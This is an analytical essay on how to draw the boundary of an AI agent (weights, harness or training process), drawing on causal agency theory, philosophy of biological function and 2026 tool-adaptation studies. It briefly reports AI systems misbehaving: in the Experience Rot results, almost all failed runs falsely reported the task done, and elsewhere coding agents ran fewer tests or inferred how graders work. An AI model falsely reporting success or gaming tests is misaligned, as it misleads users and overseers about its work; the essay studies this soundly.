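OpenAI complained that the official harness removed something its models had always had in training. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. Both points are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports results with and without those settings separately, reasoning that they measure different things.

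Training may have fitted GPT-6 Astra's weights to a particular kind of memory, which would explain the gap of about 37 points. But retained reasoning is also useful information, so a model that had never trained with it might benefit too. Separating these explanations would require training a second copy of the model without retained reasoning and testing both copies in both harnesses.

Neither score reliably predicts how well GPT-6 Astra will perform in a developer's own harness. If that harness discards the model's reasoning between calls, 62.7% is probably the better estimate.

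## Whether the training process is part of the agent

In the Harness-Zero experiments, a model that had learned to imitate attempts made in a specialized harness kept calling tools that its new harness didn't have. More training in the new harness would presumably have stopped these calls. The weights together with the process that updates them could therefore have adapted to the new harness, although the weights alone did not.

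*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

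### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
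- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it goes right. If someone changes q to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, the two figures swap and it goes left. It would also go left if q stayed at 0.9 and p fell to 0.25, because trying to go left would then usually take it right.

Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens in one round, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Lifting the mouse into the left square once changes an object-level variable but not the decision rule. Moving the cheese in every round changes a mechanism, and the mouse has time to learn a new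 rule.

To find agents, an algorithm changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed and draws an arrow to each variable that responds. It then tests whether each response is a means to something else. The mouse stops adapting to the slipperiness if the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, so the mouse's position was only a means. The mouse's response to the cheese has no further purpose in the model. A second algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, and it assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent when these direct responses connect them. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right agents under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

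### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat won't adapt to the change and will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

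Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would behave differently only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy generally does not.

Suppose the date-parser agent's editing tool numbers lines from 1, and a developer changes it to count from 0. If the developer makes the change before training, edits that use the old numbering change the wrong line, the tests fail, and the policy gradient makes the new numbering more probable. If the change comes after training and the weights have learned only to count from 1, the agent edits the wrong line every time.

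Counting the training process as part of the agent draws a wider boundary than the training criterion does. The agent then includes the trainer, although nothing optimizes the trainer. It also includes the outer loop of population-based training and the teacher model that detected Tang and colleagues' coding agent running fewer tests and built a tool to compensate. For most products, the agent would stay with the developer, and users would receive only something it made. Cursor's Composer is an exception because its training process keeps running on live use and could adapt later versions to a changed tool.

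Including the creation process can also reveal influence that is not apparent from a system's design. One proposal for content recommenders is to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions does not increase their reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit this model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The whole system therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though the reward never depends directly on what people do.

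### Adapting without new weights

Unlike a thermostat, a language model can adjust to a change in the equipment it uses by reading about it. If the context includes a note that the editing tool now counts from 0, the date-parser agent will probably subtract one from its line numbers, with no change to its weights.

Whether this counts as adapting its policy depends on what "policy" means. The definition used in the training objective is too strict here. It treats the policy π as a fixed function from contexts to actions, so a notice changes the context and therefore the action but not the function, and a frozen model never adapts. By that definition people might never adapt either, because their reactions might also follow a fixed rule if we counted everything they had ever learned as input, yet Kenton and colleagues regard humans as clear cases of agents.

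An appendix to their paper supports a looser reading. Its example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward for each choice. The choice in round 2 depends on the choice and reward in round 1. If we leave round 1 out of the model, there is a direct arrow from the rewards to the decision rule for round 2, as the definition requires.

Earlier turns in a conversation can serve as round 1. Once they have shown that the tool counts lines from 0, the model follows a different rule for turning "change line 40" into a tool call, although its weights have not changed. The frozen network that learned to switch levers after a few failures passes in the same way.

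Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, makes a related distinction in a comment on its online summary, zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022). He suggests that a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers, because evolution under other conditions would have given people different reflexes. A "proper agent" would be agentic in itself. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt calls these thoughts half-developed.

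In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, varying in speed, effectiveness and the range of changes it covers. They think language models probably belong at the highest of four levels, with systems that learn from others, because people can teach them some things in a prompt. The 2022 conclusion about frozen policies therefore has to be tested on language models rather than simply applied to them.

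### Which changes a frozen model adapts to

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) nearly ran the causal test. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the field for an event's participants was named "attendees" or "guests", or whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. Six models did the same tasks on both versions. The service gave the same reply to wrong and correct calls, but a model could search the documentation or read back what the service had stored.

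| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The left-hand column of success rates shows that frozen models can adapt their behaviour to either version of a tool when they have not used it before and can read how it works. When the documentation was incomplete, they relied on their own assumptions, which were sometimes wrong.

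After one success with the other version of the tool, the models mostly copied their earlier call, even when the tool definition in their context listed the new field. One model wrote that a field was no longer listed but used it anyway because it had worked before. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done.

A notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%, while attaching the documentation to the request raised it to 99%. An instruction to read back the stored result raised success to 91%, and to 69% when the documentation was incomplete, but more than doubled the number of model calls. The weights were the same in all these conditions, so whether a frozen model adapts can depend on what the harness puts in its context. A harness that forces a check after each change may pass a test that the model alone fails.

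Agents that retain experience in their context may also check less when coding. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that learn from earlier attempts through their context with those that learn through weight updates. On SWE-bench tasks, the agents that learned through their context spent fewer turns searching and reading the repository, while those that changed only their weights stayed closer to the baseline. Fewer lookups save time as long as nothing important has changed.

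Some models can also adapt to changes that nobody announces. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, gave command-line tools random names, so that models had to find out by trial what each one did. In a harder version, some of the names were swapped between tasks. Each model attempted 20 episodes of five tasks, and these are the shares of episodes it completed:

| Model | Fixed names | Swapped names |
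|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 0% |

GPT-5.4's score of zero is weak evidence about whether it can adapt, because it rarely finished an episode even with fixed names. The two strongest models in the table clearly meet the causal definition, which requires only that the policy change. Toh and colleagues fairly criticize the agents as inefficient, because they recovered through exhaustive search when they could have deduced the new names from the pattern of swaps.

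They may have done better than the models in *Experience Rot* partly because a wrong guess could return an explicit error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found in 1,920 trials that whether agents detected faults depended on such signals. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several interchangeable groups of tools, changed which group was reliable without telling the agents, and compared them with others whose tools stayed the same. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Frontier models kept calling the reliable group, but they also called the others.

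Training affects how well a frozen model adapts. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model by imitation and, separately, by reinforcement learning with GRPO. They then changed a tool that multiplied prices by 0.5 so that it multiplied them by 0.1, and updated its description. The model trained by reinforcement learning followed the new rule better, while the one trained by imitation more often went back to 0.5. Both did badly when the descriptions reversed the order in which tools had to run, often following the old order.

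Lv and colleagues greatly reduced the imitator's weakness by adding disturbed examples to its training. Before this change, the model's accuracy was 45.3 points lower when a tool redirected it to a replacement than when the tools were unchanged. The new training reduced this gap to 5.3 points. The ability to adapt without retraining therefore has to come partly from training, so an agent can be "proper" in Everitt's sense because of how it was trained.

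A frozen language model can pass the causal test by itself when it can read about a change or see its effects, and the best models do so reliably in some settings. It often fails when the change is unannounced and an old method has already worked. A change that the model has no way to detect is not a fair test, because the definition assumes that the agent can learn of the change.

### Adapting for the sake of a goal

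An agent should also adapt because of the outcome it is after. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by having GPT-OSS-20B try to reach a goal square in a grid. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This resembles moving the cheese, but it is an easier test because the model could see the whole map and its moves always worked the same way.

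A variation with a key comes closer to testing whether the model treats something as a means or an end. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and a perfect goal-seeker would not have gone out of its way for it. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its few non-optimal moves were towards the key, so it treated the key mostly, but not entirely, as a means.

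Training can also leave a model with habits that don't depend on its goal. *EVOKE* (2026) gives the example of a checkout page, where an agent should place the order if the user wants to buy now but return to the cart if the user wants to change the selection. If every page in training comes with only one goal, a policy can learn a usual action for each page. EVOKE keeps the page fixed and changes the goal, so the policy has to use the goal.

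We can apply other measures to a frozen model without retraining it or changing its tools. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat something as an agent if assuming it has a goal helps us predict its behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of those capabilities. A high score on either measure doesn't establish that the model would adapt. A thermostat connected to a normal heater would presumably look goal-directed too.

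### An actor and a critic

Even when a system is clearly adapting, it may be unclear how many agents it contains. Kenton and colleagues consider a simple actor-critic system, a relative of PPO. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If the critic predicts Y for that action and the reward is R, the critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exact. The actor's utility is Y.

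Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 for a general repair of the date parser and 0.3 for a special case, so the actor chooses the general repair. Now the tests change, and only the special case passes. If we hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still chooses the general repair, because its utility hasn't changed. But the critic has an incentive to change, because its squared error for the general repair is now 0.64. Once the critic revises its predictions, the actor switches to the special case. The method therefore finds two agents: the critic, which aims at accurate predictions, and the actor, which aims at high ones.

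If we leave out the critic and model only the action, its effects and the reward, a change in the tests changes the action. The method then finds one agent, which aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a model in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not, because it wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward.

In practice, PPO also trains the actor on real rewards, so the actor and critic are less separate. GRPO has no critic, and users of a model trained with PPO don't receive the critic. So even if there are two agents during training, we can't infer how many are in the product. In the comments on the online summary, zac_kenton expects that simplifying a model will usually preserve whether it contains any agent, but not how many, and adds that there are no results on this yet.

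### One reward for several roles

The method can also merge separate agents. In another example, a human and a robot both want the outcome the human prefers, but only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Because all their decisions respond directly to the same utility, the algorithm assigns them to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect. The method assumes that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent, which is false when separate agents share a utility.

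The same thing happens with an orchestrator and its sub-agents. Suppose one sub-agent finds every call to the date parser, another writes a test, and the trainer rewards both of them and the orchestrator only for whether the final patch passes. Every decision responds directly to the test result, so the method finds one agent whether or not the roles share weights. The result is therefore no evidence that the team is one agent, though that may be a reasonable description when the roles do share weights.

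A small change in how we model the same training code can reverse the answer. In Hong and colleagues' system, the main agent's reward depends on the final answer, while the sub-agent's reward combines the final answer with formatting and a judgement of the subtask. If we list those three as separate utilities, both roles respond directly to the final answer and the method merges them. If we add the sub-agent's combined score as a separate variable, the final answer becomes only a means to a higher score for the sub-agent, and the method finds two agents.

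Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version could separate agents by what each decision can take into account. If two sub-agents search for the bug at the same time without seeing each other's choices, the best place for each to look depends on the other's rule for choosing. This circular dependence could mark them as two agents, even if they share weights. But the same criterion might also divide a single coding agent whose harness deletes its history between context windows, because its later decisions could no longer take into account what it knew earlier.

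### The choice of variables

The main limit of the method, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, is that its result depends on which variables the model includes. Their example has a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model includes the blueprint but leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. A later version of the abstract, in Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

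In a model of the coding agent's whole training run, the final weights could count as a decision made in order to pass tests. In a model of one session after release, individual tool calls could count as decisions if the frozen weights adapt to how the tools work. If the model leaves out the training run and the weights don't adapt, it may not contain an agent at all.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the online summary, objects that the method also requires someone to decide what counts as a policy and what merely happens in one round. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replies that repeated rounds provide a natural division, as in the bandit example. This answer works well for training, where the trainer runs many attempts under the same conditions. It helps less with a single long session, in which the agent may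 use the editing tool 50 times while the repository and the agent's notes and context change between calls.

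## Arguments for and against a boundary set by training

Before the causal method can find an agent, someone has to choose which variables to include. A defender of the training criterion can propose basing that choice on how the system was trained. If training shaped some parts of a coding system to pass tests and left the others unchanged, the training record might show which parts make up the agent, regardless of what an observer finds convenient to model.

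### What selection kept, and why

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but biologists regard only the pumping as its function. Selected-effects accounts explain the difference through history. Animals still have hearts because pumping, unlike the noise, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an early formula by the philosopher Larry Wright, in which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there.

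The formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose someone grips a pole, and an electric current runs through them and stops them from letting go. They are still holding on because holding on lets the current through, but letting the current through is hardly the function of holding on. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by requiring that functions come from a process of selection. Their accounts also allow a part to have a function that it can't perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so we can call the gland defective and not merely unusual.

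Selection in this sense can happen within a single lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes Justin Garson's version of the theory, in which a trait can gain a function because an organism keeps it while losing others. GRPO fits this description well. If running the tests before submitting made attempts at the date-parser bug more successful, training strengthened the habit for that reason, and the habit's function is to catch mistakes. Training gave no function to the harness, which stayed as its programmers wrote it.

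The best argument for the training criterion is that the history of training explains why the trained part behaves as it does and provides a standard that it can fail to meet.

### From functions to goals

A heart has a function but is not an agent, so an agent must have something more. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for this difference in the kind of learning a system has undergone. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with something in its environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, would meet it too, since it learned to answer "panda" to panda-like patterns, although it pursues no goal. AlexNet's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so learning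 about the effects of its answers would not have improved its performance.

Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must work to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes. Reinforcement learning does this even in simple forms that record only how much reward followed an action, without modeling where the action leads. GRPO is similar in this respect, so a coding agent trained with it should meet Butlin's condition.

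Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a frozen policy is an agent, but Butlin counts it as one, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Butlin also argues that functions can belong to features of a system, such as a combination of weights, while goals belong to whole systems, because it is whole systems that interact with an environment over an episode.

Butlin's account avoids one of the stranger results of the literal training criterion. Zeng and colleagues trained only small adapters, so under the literal criterion the adapter is the agent and the rest of the network is its environment. On Butlin's account, the adapter is a feature that training modified, and the goal belongs to the system that has that feature.

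But both the network and the complete product, with its harness and tools, have the adapter and interact with the repository over an episode. Butlin's general description of learning begins with an entity and an environment that exchange inputs, outputs and feedback. It assumes a boundary, so it can't be used to determine one. Butlin gives good support for using the training criterion to decide whether a system has goals, but much less for using it to decide where the system ends.

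Butlin also denies that a system is an agent if supervised learning taught it to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does, because that learning process was not sensitive to instrumental value. Surprisingly, this means that two coding agents could search, edit and test in exactly the same way, yet only one would have the goal of repairing the date parser. But Butlin allows that a language model could act instrumentally through reasoning if it can predict what its outputs will lead to, evaluate the results and choose accordingly. Coding models that reason before they act may qualify in this way even if they learned by imitation.

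### A chain of effects

Even a complete history of how a trait was selected can leave its function unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of an antelope gene that alters haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope climb to richer pasture and so improves its health and its chances of reproducing. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so any of them could be its function.

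A good edit to the date parser starts a similar chain. The parser now accepts empty strings, so the hidden tests pass, the reward is 1 and the update strengthens the habit that produced the edit. This history can rule out a side effect, such as a neat comment that happened to accompany successful edits, but it doesn't so easily distinguish between correct code, passed tests and reward, because each contributed to the update.

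Neander's reply, developed for perception, looks at what a mechanism can detect. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and so gets fed, but its visual system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. Similarly, training can't have selected a network for responding to reward if the network couldn't detect or infer it. But a coding model can read test output and guess how a grader works, as the late checkpoints in Højmark and colleagues' study appeared to do. Applying Neander's reply to such a model requires evidence about what its network represents, which a record of rewards and updates doesn't contain.

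The chain also passes through the harness, because an edit changes nothing until the editing tool carries it out. The tool therefore helps explain which habits survived, but it does so equally well whether we count it as part of the agent or as the nearest part of its environment.

### Weights without a history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical duplicate of himself. This "Swampman" would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history. On a selected-effects account, his organs therefore have no functions, and on the theories of meaning built on such accounts, his thoughts are about nothing.

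Now suppose that a random-number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained date-parser model. The two files repair the same bugs in the same way. The training criterion gives the trained model a boundary but gives the random one a different boundary or none at all, because nothing optimized it. (An ordinary download doesn't raise this problem, since copying connects it to the trained original.)

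Selected-effects theorists often accept this kind of result. Butlin agrees that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Dretske defends a similar verdict by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the fuel gauge doesn't move. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything, though we are tempted to say it is. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases don't determine what a real kind is. A liquid that looks just like water but has a different molecular structure isn't water, even if people would call it water.

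These replies are reasonable for functions, since whether something is broken may well depend on what it is for. They are less convincing for an agent's boundary if we want the boundary to help predict behaviour. If two files are identical, knowing which one came from training doesn't help us predict what either will do. Training records are useful in practice because nobody can work out from billions of weights how a model will behave. The Swampman objection therefore weakens the claim that training sets the boundary, but training is still good evidence about an agent.

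### Trained weights in a new harness

Nobody will come across weights that formed by accident, but developers regularly put a trained model into a harness it never trained with. For example, a model that Ye and colleagues trained by imitation kept calling tools that its new harness didn't have. If the agent is the policy, it was doing what it had learned in training, but in the wrong environment. If the agent is the new combination of model and harness, training never selected it for anything, so, like Dretske's gauge, it strictly speaking can't malfunction.

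A user would still call the product broken, and rightly, because the relevant standard is what its developer designed it to do, not what it was trained to do.

Biologists face a related problem with traits whose use changes. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. "Modern history" versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection. On this view, further training in a new harness could give the weights new functions suited to it. But critics complain that these accounts don't make clear when a trait gains or loses a function. It would be just as hard to say how many updates in a new harness are enough to give the weights a new function.

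Organizational accounts do not require a history of selection. According to the biology entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they give the heart the function of pumping because pumping maintains the body, which maintains the heart. Swampman's heart could have a function on some versions of this account. The account would offer little basis for assigning functions to the date-parser agent, because the company that runs the servers keeps the agent in existence and the agent itself contributes almost nothing to this.

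### One learning process under two boundaries

A more technical reason to doubt that training sets the boundary is that the same learning process can fit more than one boundary. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a learner that plays Atari games. Software reduces the resolution of each screen before passing it to the learner's network. We can treat this preprocessing as part of the agent or part of the environment.

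A small example shows what depends on the choice of boundary. Suppose a game shows screen A or screen B, each half the time. Pressing left on A or right on B earns 1, and pressing the wrong button earns 0. A preprocessor turns both screens into the same grey square.

If the preprocessor is inside the agent, the environment supplies A or B, and the best policy for that environment presses the correct button every time. The optimal value is the highest average reward that any policy could earn, which here is 1. If the preprocessor is outside the agent, the environment supplies only grey squares, so every policy is right half the time and the optimal value is 1/2.

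The learner's network receives grey squares in both cases. If it presses left with probability p, its average reward is

J = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is, so the gradient is zero.

| Preprocessor | Optimal value | Learner's average reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Outside the agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The same learner is either far from optimal or perfect, depending on where we draw the agent's boundary. Jiang explains that many algorithms behave identically under both descriptions, because they use only the numbers that the learner computes from a screen, and those numbers don't change. The policy gradient is also the same under both descriptions, as long as the preprocessor is fixed. A fixed step contains no θ, so it adds nothing to the gradient whether we write it into π or into H.

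However, theoretical guarantees can change with how situations are grouped into states. In one of Jiang's examples, there are two equally common situations, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner's only hypothesis is that the action earns 0.5 in both. If the situations count as different states, the hypothesis is wrong in each, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. If they count as a single state, the hypothesis is exact and the theorem guarantees 0.5. Jiang develops another analysis that guarantees 0.5 under either description.

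The average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary either, since anyone can estimate it by running attempts and averaging the results. This is a difficulty for the training criterion, because the objective J is such an average. The data, the objective and the updates are the same whether the preprocessor is inside or outside the boundary, so the training process gives no reason to choose one boundary over the other.

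Methods that restart from the middle of an attempt are an exception. Jiang notes that if a trainer copies a simulator's entire memory, including its random-number generator, later chance events come out the same way every time. If the trainer instead replays the earlier observations and actions, those events can turn out differently. RTPO, which restarts coding attempts from a copy of the environment, would face this choice with a flaky test. If the copy fixed the test's random seed, the credit for a turn would reflect one lucky or unlucky outcome instead of an average. Such a method does depend on a boundary, but an engineer chooses that boundary by deciding what to copy.

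Jiang also shows that a mismatch between boundaries can make imitation useless. Suppose some earlier moves in the game make screen A certain. A learner that sees only grey squares should make those moves and then press left. A demonstrator that sees the original screens wins every time without those moves, so it has no reason to make them, and the learner can't learn them by copying. Something similar may explain why Ye and colleagues' model learned so little from a reviewer that already knew the answers.

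### A harness that summarizes

A harness that summarizes a long session can hide information from the model, just as the preprocessor does. Suppose a date test fails because of the parser in half of all sessions and because of the clock setting in the other half. The model finds the cause, but the harness then replaces the history with only the summary "a date test fails". If the model must now choose one repair, it will be right half the time.

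If the summarizer counts as part of the agent, the agent knew the cause and forgot it; otherwise, the agent did as well as anyone could with the information it received. An engineer told that the agent forgets things may try to retrain the model, while one told that it received a poor summary will rewrite the summarizer. If the summarizer is a fixed program, GRPO computes the same update under both descriptions.

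The case is different if the model in training writes the summary itself. Let q be the probability that it mentions the cause, and suppose it then always chooses the right repair. The success rate is

J = q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½ + ½ · q

If a single logit sets q, as in the earlier example of running the tests, the gradient is q(1 − q)/2, or 0.125 when q is 0.5, so training will teach the model to mention the cause. If the trainer treats the summary as environment and masks its tokens, this part of the gradient disappears and training no longer raises q.

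The training criterion can distinguish a summarizer that learns from one that doesn't, but it gives no reason to place a fixed summarizer inside or outside the agent. The same problem applies to most of a typical harness, which is also fixed.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, consider how the theory changes if constructing the state, the summary of information on which an agent bases its choices, counts as part of intelligent behaviour rather than preparation for it. They argue that maximizing reward is then not enough and propose a further principle, coherence between the agent and its environment.

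### Agency relative to a frame

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. It credits this observation to Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?*, which also discusses the boundary between agent and environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues for the stronger conclusion that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments someone must make before applying the concept of agency.

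They start from a definition with four conditions, each of which calls for a choice:

| Condition | Choice it requires | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What is inside | Whether to include the notes file |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | Whether to list the loop that restarts it separately |
| It has a goal | What counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal | Whether it aims at correct code or passed tests |
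| It adapts to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | Whether reading a notice changes its policy |

For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Harutyunyan notes that we could reasonably count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their causal method depends on the choice of variables.

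Goals are hard to attribute because almost any behaviour fits some goal. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A reward function that is always zero is consistent with every behaviour, since no action scores higher than another. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which of these goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts also depends on whether we read "policy" strictly or loosely, as with the frozen models discussed earlier.

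Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that someone has to make these choices, but their argument doesn't support their claim that the choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a driver can't avoid a fine by choosing a frame in which the car is at rest. Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim for later work. They also recognize that the boundary may be a special case, since choosing one may just mean choosing which system to talk about. Two engineers who disagree about whether the harness belongs to the agent might then be describing two different systems without disagreeing about either.

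*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that requiring an external agent to define a system's boundary leads to an infinite regress. That agent would also need a boundary, which another agent would have to define. This would be a serious problem for a theory of how the first agents came to exist, but it is less of a problem for an engineer, who can decide what to include in a test without first defining their own boundary.

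If Abel and colleagues are right, the training criterion is one possible frame. It can still be a good one, but its defenders have to explain what purpose it serves.

### Frames that predict, and questions that differ

Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea, mentioned earlier, could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. They leave the details open, but results from earlier experiments show how such a rule might work.

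Xu and colleagues' untrained model solved far more bugs in the Qwen Code harness than in Codex. Anyone who treats the weights as the agent and predicts one success rate for every harness will therefore predict its performance poorly. Treating each combination of model and harness as a separate agent avoids this error.

For other predictions, the weights are the better choice. In the earlier example, a model that had learned the habit of running the tests scored the same as a model whose harness supplied the habit. Those scores alone give no reason to expect the second model to do worse in a plain harness. Training history helps because it shows which model had to learn the habit.

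No single frame predicts best for every purpose, and some philosophers of biology have accepted a similar conclusion about functions. Selected-effects accounts explain why a trait is there. Robert Cummins instead analyses how a part contributes to what the whole system can do, whatever the part's history. Pluralists, including Millikan, think that biology may need both. A developer who wants to know why the model searches the repository twice before editing should look at what training rewarded, but an explanation of how the product repairs bugs has to include the harness, even if nobody ever optimized it.

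History is also sometimes unavailable. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argue that palaeontologists generally can't recover what selection favoured in extinct animals, so they have to work out functions from what the fossils show the parts could do. Customers of a commercial model are in much the same position if the company keeps its training process secret. They can test what the model does in their own harness, but they can't apply a criterion that depends on how it was trained.

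When people choose an agent's boundary to suit each question, they may pick the one that gives the answer they want. A company could count the harness as part of its agent when it advertises a benchmark score and as part of the customer's environment when the agent deletes a file. It can avoid this by stating the boundary before the test and keeping the same one when it reports failures. It could use the unit that training optimizes as that boundary, provided it also says whether it means the weights, the policy or the whole trained system.
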